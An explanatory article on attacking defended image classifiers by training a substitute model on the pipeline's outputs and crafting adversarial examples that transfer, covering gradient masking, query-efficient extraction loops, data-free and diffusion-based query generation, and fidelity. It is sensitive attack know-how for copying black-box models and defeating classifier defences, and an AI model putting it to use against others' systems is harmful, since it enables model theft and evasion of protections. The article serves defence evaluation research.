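# Attacking a defended image classifier through a distilled substitute

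## Background: defended pipelines, adversarial examples and black-box access

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image changed, within a small fixed limit, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. A person would normally give both versions the same label. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, when two groups independently found ways to make such images with gradients. Many of these defences add stages around the classifier that clean the image before classification, alter it at random or reject it. A *pipeline* is the whole system that turns an image into an answer, including these stages.

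Defended pipelines are hard to attack with the usual methods, which differentiate the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, because some stages have no useful derivative and an outsider may not have the weights. An attacker can instead collect the pipeline's outputs on many images, train an ordinary network on them, and craft adversarial examples on that network (the *substitute*), hoping that they also fool the pipeline (the *target*). An example that fools the target has *transferred*. Researchers mainly use this method to test defences.

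### Logits and gradients

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a classifier as two steps. The network first computes a vector Z(x) of *logits*, one raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest number. A system that returns only that class gives *hard labels*.

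Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L(x, y), which is large when the network does badly on an image x with correct label y. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass if the attacker has the weights and every operation between image and loss has a derivative.

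In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model to explain why changes too small to see can affect a classifier. In this model, a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker may shift each value by at most ε. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn, so for a fixed ε the effect grows with n. A 32×32 colour image, the format of the research dataset CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values, and a 224×224 one has 150,528, so at equal ε and m the attacker can move the score 49 times as far on the larger image. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argue that designers make them behave nearly linearly because this makes training easier. Their evidence is that an attack derived from the linear model works on deep networks.

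### How small is small

Image files usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers rescale this to the range from 0 to 1, so one brightness level is 1/255. The two usual limits on an attacker are these:

- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) means at most 8 brightness levels per channel: a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image may move by as much at the same time.
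- The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Taking a single channel of one pixel from 0 to 255 costs 1.0. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels costs about 1.74.

An l2 limit therefore lets the attacker make a large change in one place, which an l-infinity limit forbids. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither perfectly measures what people see. They also point out that a real image has to consist of whole brightness levels, so the attacker must round the result, and rounding can stop a very small perturbation from working. l2 figures are not always comparable across papers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises by the number of pixels, so its limit of 0.005 is not comparable with a raw distance.

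An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, many of them similar. Athalye and colleagues prefer targeted attacks there because an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, which doesn't mean much.

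### Four gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). It moves every pixel value by the full allowed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside the allowed limit if it has left. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start PGD from random points within the limit. Across 100,000 restarts on a given image, they found that the final losses cluster tightly, so they treat PGD as about the best attack that uses only gradients.

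The momentum iterative method (MIM) also takes repeated steps, but follows a running sum of gradients. At each step it multiplies the old sum by a decay factor, adds the normalised new gradient, and moves along the sign of the result. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, designed it to produce adversarial examples that transfer to other models.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, with no fixed limit on the change's size. It minimises the size of the change plus c times a term that stays positive until the logit of the chosen class exceeds all the others. A further setting, κ, requires that logit to exceed the others by a margin, which increases the distortion but produces examples that transfer better.

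An attack that succeeds more often on the attacker's own network can succeed less often on another. Dong and colleagues crafted examples on one ImageNet network, Inception v3, and submitted them to another, Inception v4. Plain iteration without momentum fooled v3 every time, but its *transfer success rate*, the share of examples made on one model that fool the target, was only 22.8% on v4. The cruder FGSM did worse on v3 (72.3%) and better on v4 (28.2%). Adding momentum to the iteration kept the 100% on v3 and raised the rate on v4 to 48.8%. They attribute plain iteration's poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that its examples come to depend on some peculiarity of the first network that the second doesn't share.

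### The pipeline as one function

The pipeline computes S(x) = f(t(x)), where t is all the processing applied to the image x before it reaches the classifier f. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) uses this composition even for routine steps such as resizing. Even routine steps can change how S responds to its input. For example, if t crops a 256×256 image to its central 224×224 pixels, about 23% of the pixels have no effect on the output. More generally, t may map many neighbouring images to the same processed image, in which case S gives the same output for all of them.

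If the processing is random, the pipeline computes S(x) = f(t_r(x)), where the system draws a new r for each submission, so the same image can get different answers. If the pipeline also has a detector d, it refuses the image when d(x) = 1 and otherwise returns f(t_r(x)). An adversarial example must then get past d as well as change the label. The detector may use the processed image or the logits as well as the raw image.

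Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, divide defences into "fortifying" ones, which try to give the correct class anyway, and "detecting" ones, which reject. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, use a finer division by mechanism. For the stages of a pipeline, the useful kinds are roughly:

- A fixed transformation does the same thing to every image. Feature Distillation, for instance, applies a modified JPEG compression that spares the frequencies the classifier relies on and coarsens the rest.
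- A random transformation varies from one submission to the next. Barrage of Random Transforms draws from ten groups of operations (swirling, zooming, colour changes and so on) and randomises their order and their settings.
- A purifier tries to restore the image to what it was before the attack. ComDefend squeezes 24-bit pixels into a 12-bit code with one network, adds noise to the code, and reconstructs the image with a second network.
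- An ensemble combines several classifiers by averaging or voting.
- A detector refuses. The Odds are Odd makes several noisy copies of the image and runs a statistical test on their logits.

Actual defences mix these kinds. Buffer Zones runs several classifiers, each behind its own secret fixed transformation, and rejects the image unless all of them agree. It is therefore an ensemble, a transformation and a detector at once, but it greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. Some defences also change f itself, by retraining it or altering its internal functions.

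### Gradient masking

Suppose t rounds each brightness value to the nearest of eight levels. The derivative of t is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of S is the gradient of f multiplied by zero, so it gives PGD no direction to step in. Rounding may remove some perturbations, but adversarial examples still exist because a perturbation that pushes enough values over a rounding threshold still changes what f receives.

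Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) named this *gradient masking* in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They noted that a model without useful gradients is often still vulnerable to adversarial examples that affect a smooth version of the same model, so an attacker who can obtain a smooth version doesn't need the target's gradients. This observation explains much of the later work.

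Athalye and colleagues found that when a defence's design makes masking inevitable, its gradients can be missing or wrong, vary with the defence's random draws, or shrink or explode in very deep computations. They warn that gradient search is probably stuck if attacks without gradient access beat attacks that have it, or if random search finds adversarial examples where gradient search fails.

Papernot and colleagues found a clear case of a substitute attack outperforming a direct one, which is a sign that a defense is hiding gradients. They hardened a classifier by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. When the training examples had size 0.15, direct attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time and the substitute's examples 38.54%. At attack size 0.4, the rates were 43.29% and 71.25%. With training examples of size 0.3, the substitute's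 advantage mostly vanished. At attack size 0.3, the direct attack succeeded 0.91% of the time and the substitute's examples 1.31%, while at 0.4 the rates were 29.56% and 10.30%. So the weaker training had largely hidden the gradients, while the stronger training had made the classifier harder to fool. The direct attack was also more effective against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues hardened with PGD, as expected when gradients aren't hidden. The network's accuracy was 46% against the strongest direct attack and more than 64% against transferred examples.

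Whether a defence masks its gradients depends on the attack, though. Papernot and colleagues also tested *defensive distillation*, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs (a different sense of distillation from copying a model). FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network but succeeded through a substitute. Carlini and Wagner attacked the same defence directly, using a better objective, and had 100% success. Athalye and colleagues also repaired the gradients instead of avoiding them with a substitute. Where t(x) ≈ x, they run t normally in the forward direction and treat it as the identity when computing the gradient. Where t is random, they average gradients over many draws. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks reduced six of the seven, on their own, to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the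 seventh, the purifier Defense-GAN, to 55%.

These repairs need the weights of f. An attacker without them can query the pipeline, but defensive stages interfere with that as well. Mahmood and colleagues note that masking can neutralise attacks that estimate gradients from scores, and that attacks using hard labels reportedly do badly on randomised systems. Even harmless preprocessing can hinder an attack. Sitawarin and colleagues report that a standard hard-label attack needed an average l2 distortion of 3.7 against an ImageNet classifier alone, and 28.5 when a resizing or compression step was added before it. They recovered the lost performance by first identifying the preprocessor, often within a few hundred queries, so preprocessing offers little protection against an attacker who thinks to do this. A substitute lets an attacker craft examples without the target's gradients, but it must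 resemble the target closely enough for the examples to transfer.

### What the attacker has

Published attacks differ in what they allow the attacker to hold. The names are less tidy than the holdings:

| Usual name | Weights | Scores or logits | Hard labels | Target's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes, in the strictest definitions |
| Gray-box, as in Hashemi and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
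| Score-based black-box | no | yes | yes | no |
| Decision-based black-box | no | no | yes | no |
| Adaptive black-box, as in Mahmood and colleagues | no | no | yes | some or all |
| Pure black-box, as in Mahmood and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |
| Public model only | no | no | no | no |

The attacker in the last row has no access to the target and crafts examples on a published network that someone else trained for the same task. Researchers usually call this a transfer attack, or just a black-box attack. The public model was often trained on the same standard dataset as the target, so the attacker doesn't start entirely from nothing.

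Two rows of the table are identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes an attacker who sees confidence scores or logits as black-box, and uses "gray-box" only for partial inside knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Hashemi and colleagues call an attacker with logits and no inside knowledge gray-box. Mahmood and colleagues' adaptive black-box attacker labels training images by querying the defence, and so holds data that a black-box attacker in NIST's sense would not have. The meaning of "adaptive" also varies. For Mahmood and colleagues it means that the substitute learns from the defence's answers, whereas NIST uses "adaptive attacks" for attacks that take the defence's design into account, and classes them as white-box.

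NIST incorrectly describes Papernot and colleagues as training their substitute with score-based queries. The attacker in that paper saw only hard labels, which give much less information per query than scores.

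## The substitute: one network trained on the outputs of a whole system

The attacker differentiates only the substitute g, so the target pipeline S can contain rounding, random draws, a vote among classifiers or anything else without a useful gradient. Training adjusts the weights of g until g(x) matches S(x) on the images the attacker has submitted. The attacker needs only these outputs from the target, not the split S(x) = f(t(x)), so g doesn't need to contain a copy of t or f, and the attacker doesn't need to know that t exists.

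If t rounds brightness values to eight levels, as in the earlier example, an ordinary network trained on the answers usually learns a smoother function than S, one whose answer changes in roughly the same places, and PGD can follow its gradient. If t crops the image, g can learn to ignore the border pixels without containing a cropping step. It may learn this imperfectly, because the border of a photograph is often related to its subject (sky around aeroplanes). Any perturbation the attacker then puts in the border has no effect on S.

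Matching the target's answers on a finite set of images doesn't determine how g labels other images, though, and the adversarial examples will be images that the target has not yet labelled. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on which images the attacker submits, and the original method's main innovation was a way to choose them.

### The 2016 loop

Researchers already knew that adversarial examples transfer between models trained for the same task. An attacker could collect a labelled dataset, train a model on it and craft examples there, but this could take tens of thousands of labelled images. Papernot and colleagues dropped the requirement by using the target to do the labelling. Their attacker starts with a small set X₀ of images, such as ten of each digit, picks an ordinary image network as g, and repeats three steps:

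1. Submit the images in X_ρ that have no label yet, and record the class S(x) for each.
2. Train g from scratch on all the labelled images.
3. Make one new image from each old one and add it to the set:

X_ρ₊₁ = X_ρ ∪ { x + λ · sign(J_g(x)[S(x)]) : x ∈ X_ρ }

Here ρ counts the rounds, and J_g(x) is the Jacobian matrix of the substitute at x. It has one row per class and one column per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the substitute's output for that class changes with that pixel value. The attacker takes the row for the class that the target assigned to x and adds λ times the sign of each entry to the corresponding pixel value. In most of the experiments, λ was 0.1. FGSM uses the same kind of step, but here its purpose is to find an informative image to label. When λ is positive, the step raises the substitute's output for the assigned class, and the next query shows whether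 the target still assigns that class.

Labelling every possible image would give a perfect copy but is infeasible, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ greyscale images of 28×28 pixels. Papernot and colleagues also tried submitting Gaussian noise, but substitutes trained on it failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally handles. Hashemi and colleagues later submitted noisy copies of real images instead. The loop is still a standard attack, and *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) runs it as one of four attacks.

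The first target was a classifier that MetaMind, an online deep learning service, trained for the researchers on 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers didn't know its architecture. It classified 94.97% of unmodified digits correctly. One substitute began from 150 MNIST test images, and another from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, these substitutes classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly, but FGSM examples of size 0.3 crafted on them still fooled the MetaMind classifier 84.24% and 78.72% of the time. The trackpad result is more telling because that substitute started without any images from the target's dataset.

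A substitute's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. In a second experiment, on German traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. The choice of architecture appears to matter more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call it a minor factor. When they compared nine architectures on digits at size 0.4, the transfer success rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best substitute had the same architecture as the target.

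### Counting queries

The set doubles in every round, so ρ rounds from n images take n·2^ρ queries. From 100 images, six rounds take 100 × 64 = 6,400 queries and ten rounds take 102,400. (The 84.24% result started from 150 images, which makes 9,600 by the same formula.)

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing κ items from a list so that every item has the same chance. The first σ rounds double the set as before. Each later round makes new images from only κ randomly drawn old ones, so the total becomes

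n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries, and ten rounds take 3,600.

They also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. Their explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the allowed range, where clipping spoils them. A negative step also lowers the substitute's output for the assigned class and so moves the image towards a class boundary, which probably helps too. The table gives the share of MNIST test images on which a neural network substitute gave the target's answer after nine rounds, for five kinds of target:

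| Target | Plain loop | Alternating sign | Alternating sign and reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |

Reservoir sampling saves many queries but somewhat reduces the substitute's agreement with the target. The substitute copied only one target badly, the decision tree, which classifies a digit by a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is because a tree isn't differentiable. That can't be the whole explanation, because a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the most similar training image, isn't differentiable either, and the substitute copied it well. A more likely reason is that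 a tree's answer can flip when one pixel crosses a threshold, which makes its boundaries ragged. This mostly favours someone attacking a pipeline, because a stage without a derivative is no obstacle in itself, although a stage that makes the answer depend on tiny details might be.

Poor agreement didn't protect decision trees from transferred examples either. In a separate experiment, where each model learned from the original MNIST labels, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples crafted against a logistic regression model, and a vote among five different kinds of classifier misclassified 44.14% of them.

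The follow-up's last targets were MNIST digit classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's machine learning services. After 800 queries, adversarial examples with perturbation size 0.3 from logistic regression substitutes fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. Neural network substitutes needed more queries. On the Amazon model, their examples succeeded 87.44% of the time after 800 queries and 96.78% after 6,400. With both refinements, they reached 95.68% after 2,000. The researchers then added the adversarial examples to the Google model's training data and had the service train a new classifier. Examples from a new substitute fooled this classifier 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six.

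These were easy targets by current standards. A change of 0.3 is about 76 brightness levels out of 255, nearly ten times the 8 levels now usual on CIFAR-10, and Amazon disclosed in its documentation that its model was itself a logistic regression. The high rates don't carry over to harder problems. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (2025), Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran the 2016 attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 8/255 and 150,000 hard-label queries. The attack's best untargeted transfer success rate was 10.76%.

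### Hard labels, probabilities and logits

The loop uses only hard labels, but some targets return more, and the loss function changes accordingly. Write pₖ(x) for the probability that the substitute gives class k, and zₖ(x) for its logit. Write qₖ(x) and Zₖ(x) for the target's. The loss on one image is then:

- With hard labels, the cross-entropy L = −log p_c(x), where c = S(x) is the class the target named.
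- With probabilities, the cross-entropy L = −Σₖ qₖ(x) log pₖ(x).
- With logits, usually the squared difference L = Σₖ (zₖ(x) − Zₖ(x))².

A hard label leaves out the probabilities the target assigns to each class. Suppose the target gives one image the probabilities cat 0.51, dog 0.48 and truck 0.01, and another image cat 0.98, dog 0.01 and truck 0.01. The hard label is "cat" for both, but the probabilities also show that the first image lies close to the boundary with "dog", which is useful to an attacker looking for a small change that alters the answer. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

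If a hard label counts as a probability of 1 for the named class, the derivative of either cross-entropy loss with respect to the substitute's logit zₖ is pₖ − qₖ. When the substitute trains on probabilities, this gradient vanishes once its probabilities equal the target's. With hard labels, the gradient vanishes only as p_c, the substitute's probability for the named class, approaches 1, so training pushes the substitute towards certainty even on an image that the target barely classified as a cat.

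Logits add little information to exact probabilities. Since log qⱼ − log qₖ = Zⱼ − Zₖ, the probabilities already determine every difference between two logits. They omit only a constant shared by all the classes, which doesn't affect the prediction. The practical differences come from rounding and weighting. A service that rounds to two decimals turns a probability of 0.0001 into zero, so that class's logit can't be recovered. Even without rounding, cross-entropy gives such a class almost no weight, whereas the squared difference between logits weights an error in its logit as heavily as an equal error in the top class's. Some pipelines, such as those that take a majority vote, produce only counts and have no logits to return.

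Shi and colleagues compared training a substitute on probabilities with training it on hard labels. With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 88.8% accuracy with probabilities and 81.51% with hard labels. The gap was much larger for adversarial examples. With 150,000 queries and the basic iterative method (repeated FGSM steps), the untargeted transfer success rate was 98.68% with probabilities and 70.79% with hard labels. Their abstract reports the 98.68% without mentioning that this result required training on probabilities, although the paper presents the method as one for attackers who can't get them.

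More queries may make up for some of the missing information. Thesia and Suthar (2026) report in *DiMEx* that after 2,000 queries, their substitute agreed with a CIFAR-10 target on 58.3% of images when the target returned probabilities and 41.5% when it returned only hard labels. After 100,000 queries, the figures were 88.5% and 83.1%, so the gap shrank from about 17 points to 5. However, their method searches for images on which the target's probabilities have high entropy, meaning that they spread over many classes. If the target returns only a label, the entropy is zero for every image and can't guide the search, so it isn't clear what produced the hard-label figures.

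The other reason is the baseline Thesia and Suthar give for an older attack, DFME, which they credit with 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) ran DFME with probabilities and 30 million queries, and its substitute reached 59.09% accuracy. Agreement and accuracy can differ by at most the target's error rate, which was under 5% in that experiment. Thesia and Suthar's targets started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may make them easier to copy, but that hardly explains a much higher score with 300 times fewer queries.

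### Other uses of the word distillation

The loss for probabilities is also used in defensive distillation, the defence that a substitute defeated in Papernot and colleagues' tests. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) describes the procedure. The defender trains a network with a raised softmax temperature T, dividing the logits by T before the softmax to make the probabilities more even. This network then relabels the defender's training images with its probabilities, and a second network with the same architecture learns from the new labels. The defender deploys this second network at the normal temperature of 1. The defender owns both networks and hopes the second resists attack, whereas an attacker using a substitute owns only the substitute and wants it to be easy to differentiate.

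Papernot and McDaniel revised the defence after attacks had beaten it, adding an extra class for suspicious inputs. They then tested it with examples transferred from defended and undefended surrogates. These examples did about as well as direct attacks, which the researchers took as evidence that the revised defence doesn't mask its gradients. However, they trained the surrogates on the target's training data rather than on its outputs.

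People also use "distillation" to mean copying a model to gain its abilities. *RAPID* (2026), on text-to-image services, treats "model stealing" and "model distillation" as synonyms. With language models, the copier trains a cheaper model on an expensive model's answers, which *From Models to Services* (2026) calls functional imitation. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that used few resources to reproduce performance like that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

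Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two aims of copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that does the original task well, ideally better than the original. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy that gives the same answers as the target on a wide range of inputs, including the same mistakes. Most recent work on how many queries copying takes, including theirs, measures success at theft. That work is still the best available guide to the number of queries needed, but a substitute that scores well on this measure may not produce the most transferable adversarial examples.

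### Where the images come from

The most convenient images are the target's own training data, because the target's outputs for them are clear and they resemble the images the attacker will modify. Mahmood and colleagues' adaptive attacker starts from these images and relabels them. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a comparison of copying attacks, lists one that used the original data and the target's output probabilities. On CIFAR-10, it matched the target on 91.39% of images after 1,000 queries.

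Attackers without that data can use public images. Knockoff Nets, a method from 2019, submits photographs from a large collection such as ImageNet, whether or not they show anything the target was trained to recognize. A CIFAR-10 classifier must assign even a photograph of a piano to one of its ten classes, and the answer still gives some information about where its boundaries lie. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *DivQAT* (2025) describes Knockoff Nets as simple but more effective than other copying attacks, and notes that most alternatives need millions of queries. Nguyen and colleagues argue, in effect, that public images work only if they resemble the target's training data, and that accuracy drops badly otherwise. Both could be right, since CIFAR-10 shows common animals and vehicles, and public photographs of these are plentiful. The objection is stronger for classifiers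 of more specialized images, such as medical scans.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls attacks "data-free" if they start with no knowledge of the target's training data and refine generated queries using the target's answers. Typically the attacker trains a generator network alongside the substitute. The generator learns to produce images on which the substitute and the target disagree, and the substitute learns the target's answers to them. Training the generator this way requires the target's gradient, which DFME estimates by submitting many slightly changed images. DisGUIDE, a later method, avoids this by training two substitutes and having the generator look for images on which they disagree, since at least one of them must then differ from the target.

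Even so, the attack still needs many queries. DisGUIDE reached 81.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 million hard-label queries in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, and their improvement on it reached 85.24%. Accuracy also fluctuates during training, and an attacker without real images can't tell when it is high enough to stop. In one DisGUIDE run, the substitute had 51.43% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Nguyen and colleagues' method fluctuates less and reaches about 75% with 2 million queries.

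Shi and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model, which turns text into images, instead of training a generator. They made 200,000 images for each dataset from prompts like "a photo of a" followed by a class name, shrank them to the target's format, and trained the substitute on them with the class in the prompt as the label. They queried the target only after this training. They had it label a subset of the images once each, with equal numbers from each class, and continued training the substitute on those labels. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for class names by evolving the prompts automatically, and reports better copies than methods that have the names, for the same number of queries.

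These figures for CIFAR-10 show how far the costs vary:

| Images | Target's output | Queries | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (*Attackers Can Do Better*) | probabilities | 1,000 | 91.39% agreement |
| Trained generator, DFME (Nguyen and colleagues) | probabilities | 30,000,000 | 59.09% accuracy |
| Trained generator, DisGUIDE (Nguyen and colleagues) | hard labels | 10,000,000 | 81.82% accuracy |
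| Trained generator, improved (Nguyen and colleagues) | hard labels | 10,000,000 | 85.24% accuracy |
| Diffusion model (Shi and colleagues) | none | 0 | 80.6% accuracy |
| Diffusion model (Shi and colleagues) | hard labels | 5,000 | 81.51% accuracy |
| Diffusion model (Shi and colleagues) | hard labels | 200,000 | 87.86% accuracy |

The rows come from different experimental set-ups, a general problem in this field. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) offers what it describes as the first recommendations for designing and evaluating such attacks on image classifiers.

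In the zero-query row, Shi and colleagues' substitute had 80.6% accuracy before the target had labelled a single image, and 5,000 labels from the target added about one point. When they skipped the training on prompt labels and used only the target's 5,000 labels, accuracy was 47.9%. So most of the substitute's accuracy came from the diffusion model. This makes no difference to someone stealing the model, but it matters a lot to someone attacking a defended pipeline, because a substitute trained with zero queries is effectively a public model of the same task and can't have learned anything about the pipeline's purifier or transformations.

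Shi and colleagues tested only single, undefended classifiers, where a good model of the task already approximates the target fairly well. Even with these classifiers, the transfer success rate rose quickly for about five passes through the images during training on prompt labels, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They recommend stopping training early if the aim is to craft adversarial examples.

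## Fidelity: what the substitute has to match

A substitute's accuracy poorly predicts how well its adversarial examples transfer to the target, so many researchers also measure its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the target, whether or not that answer is correct. Fidelity depends on the inputs, and most papers measure it on unmodified test images, although the attacker will submit modified ones.

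### Three goals for someone copying a model

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals. With S for the target, g for the substitute and y for the correct label, they are:

- *Task accuracy*: make g(x) = y as often as possible on images from the task. The target's mistakes don't matter.
- *Fidelity*: make g(x) = S(x) as often as possible on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The substitute should repeat the target's mistakes.
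- *Functional equivalence*: make g(x) = S(x) for every possible input.

Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker who wants adversarial examples would care about fidelity over a distribution of perturbed images. If a substitute agreed with the target on 95% of unperturbed photographs but 60% of perturbed ones, "a fidelity of 95%" would be true but of little use to this attacker.

A substitute can also reach high fidelity on clean images simply by classifying them correctly. If the target is right on 95% of images, a classifier that makes no errors has 95% fidelity without having copied anything. In practice, accuracy and fidelity rise together. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using a training method that also learns from images the target hasn't labelled. After 250 queries, their copy had 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% fidelity. After 4,000, it had 93.29% accuracy and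 93.99% fidelity.

Functional equivalence means 100% fidelity on every distribution. In the worst case, someone who sees only outputs can't feasibly achieve it, because even a small network can behave unusually on a tiny fraction of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, with 8-bit pixels, a network with 3k hidden units can do so on as few as one input in 256ᵏ, and an outsider may need about 256ᵏ queries to find such an input. For 12 hidden units, that is about 4.3 billion queries.

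Ordinary networks are easier to copy. For networks with one hidden layer, Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights almost exactly. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, so along a straight line through the input space, its slope changes where a hidden unit switches on or off. That change gives the unit's incoming weights up to scale and sign. Further queries determine the signs, and least squares then recovers the last layer. After some extra training to correct numerical errors, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.31% to 100% of MNIST test images, and PGD examples crafted on the copies fooled the targets every time.

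This method needs logits in double precision and works only on very small networks. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) extended the full procedure to an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, where it took 98 minutes. A pipeline that returns only labels, or draws a random transformation for each submission, doesn't supply the precise outputs the method needs.

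An exact copy wouldn't be much use against gradient masking anyway, because it would have the same useless gradients as the target.

### An example with two pixels

In a simple example, each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, whose values may be negative. The target answers "plus" if x₁ is positive and "minus" otherwise. All the data lie near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). One attacker's substitute uses the sign of x₁, and another's uses the sign of x₂. Both substitutes agree with the target on all the data, so no test on such images can distinguish them.

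Each attacker now takes the image (1, 1) and moves it by 1.1 against the gradient of their substitute's score. The first attacker's image ends up at (−0.1, 1), which the target labels "minus". The second attacker's image ends up at (1, −0.1), which the second substitute labels "minus" but the target labels "plus", because x₁ is still 1. A longer step doesn't help, because it doesn't change x₁ either.

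The fidelity of the two substitutes depends on where one measures it:

| Inputs | Substitute using x₁ | Substitute using x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 100% | 100% |
| The same points plus Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 per pixel | 100% | 95.5% |
| Each substitute's own adversarial examples, step 1.1 | 100% | 0% |

With two classes, the last row, fidelity on adversarial examples, is also the transfer success rate. Suppose the target classified the original image correctly and the adversarial example fools the substitute. If the target agrees with the substitute on the adversarial example, the target is wrong too. With more classes, the transfer rate can be higher than fidelity, since the target may give a different wrong answer. It is unclear whether agreement on other images predicts agreement on adversarial examples.

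If the target returns its score, x₁, as well as its label, a tiny movement reveals the second substitute's error. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01) leaves the target's score at 1 but raises the substitute's to 1.01, and training on the squared difference would correct this. With only hard labels, the attacker learns nothing from this movement because both models output "plus" at both points. Hard labels reveal the error only where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. About one query in 22 lands at such a point when the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and practically none do when it is 0.1. Hashemi and colleagues' noisy queries return logits, which are more informative than hard labels.

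Photographs contain many correlated features like x₁ and x₂, such as an aeroplane's wings and the sky behind it. Clean test images will rarely show which of them a substitute relies on.

### Gradients that point the same way

Two models can give the same labels everywhere near an image even though the fastest direction out of the class is different for each. Suppose the target labels an input "plus" when x₁ + x₂ is positive, and the substitute's gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 0). The shortest path to the target's boundary runs diagonally to (0, 0), an l2 distance of 1.41. An attacker who follows the substitute's gradient changes only x₁ and still reaches the boundary, but at (−1, 1), a distance of 2, which is 1.41 times the minimum.

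*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives the general rule. For a small step of l2 length ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇ₓL_S‖ · cos θ,

where ∇ₓL_S is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A direct attack would raise it by ε · ‖∇ₓL_S‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's effect that survives the transfer, and the attacker has to take a step 1/cos θ times as long to make up for it. In the example the cosine is 0.707, and 1/0.707 is 1.41. Under an l-infinity limit, the attack depends on the sign of each entry of the gradient instead. The same substitute then does worse: the best attack moves both pixels by 1, while the substitute's moves one pixel by 2 and leaves the other alone.

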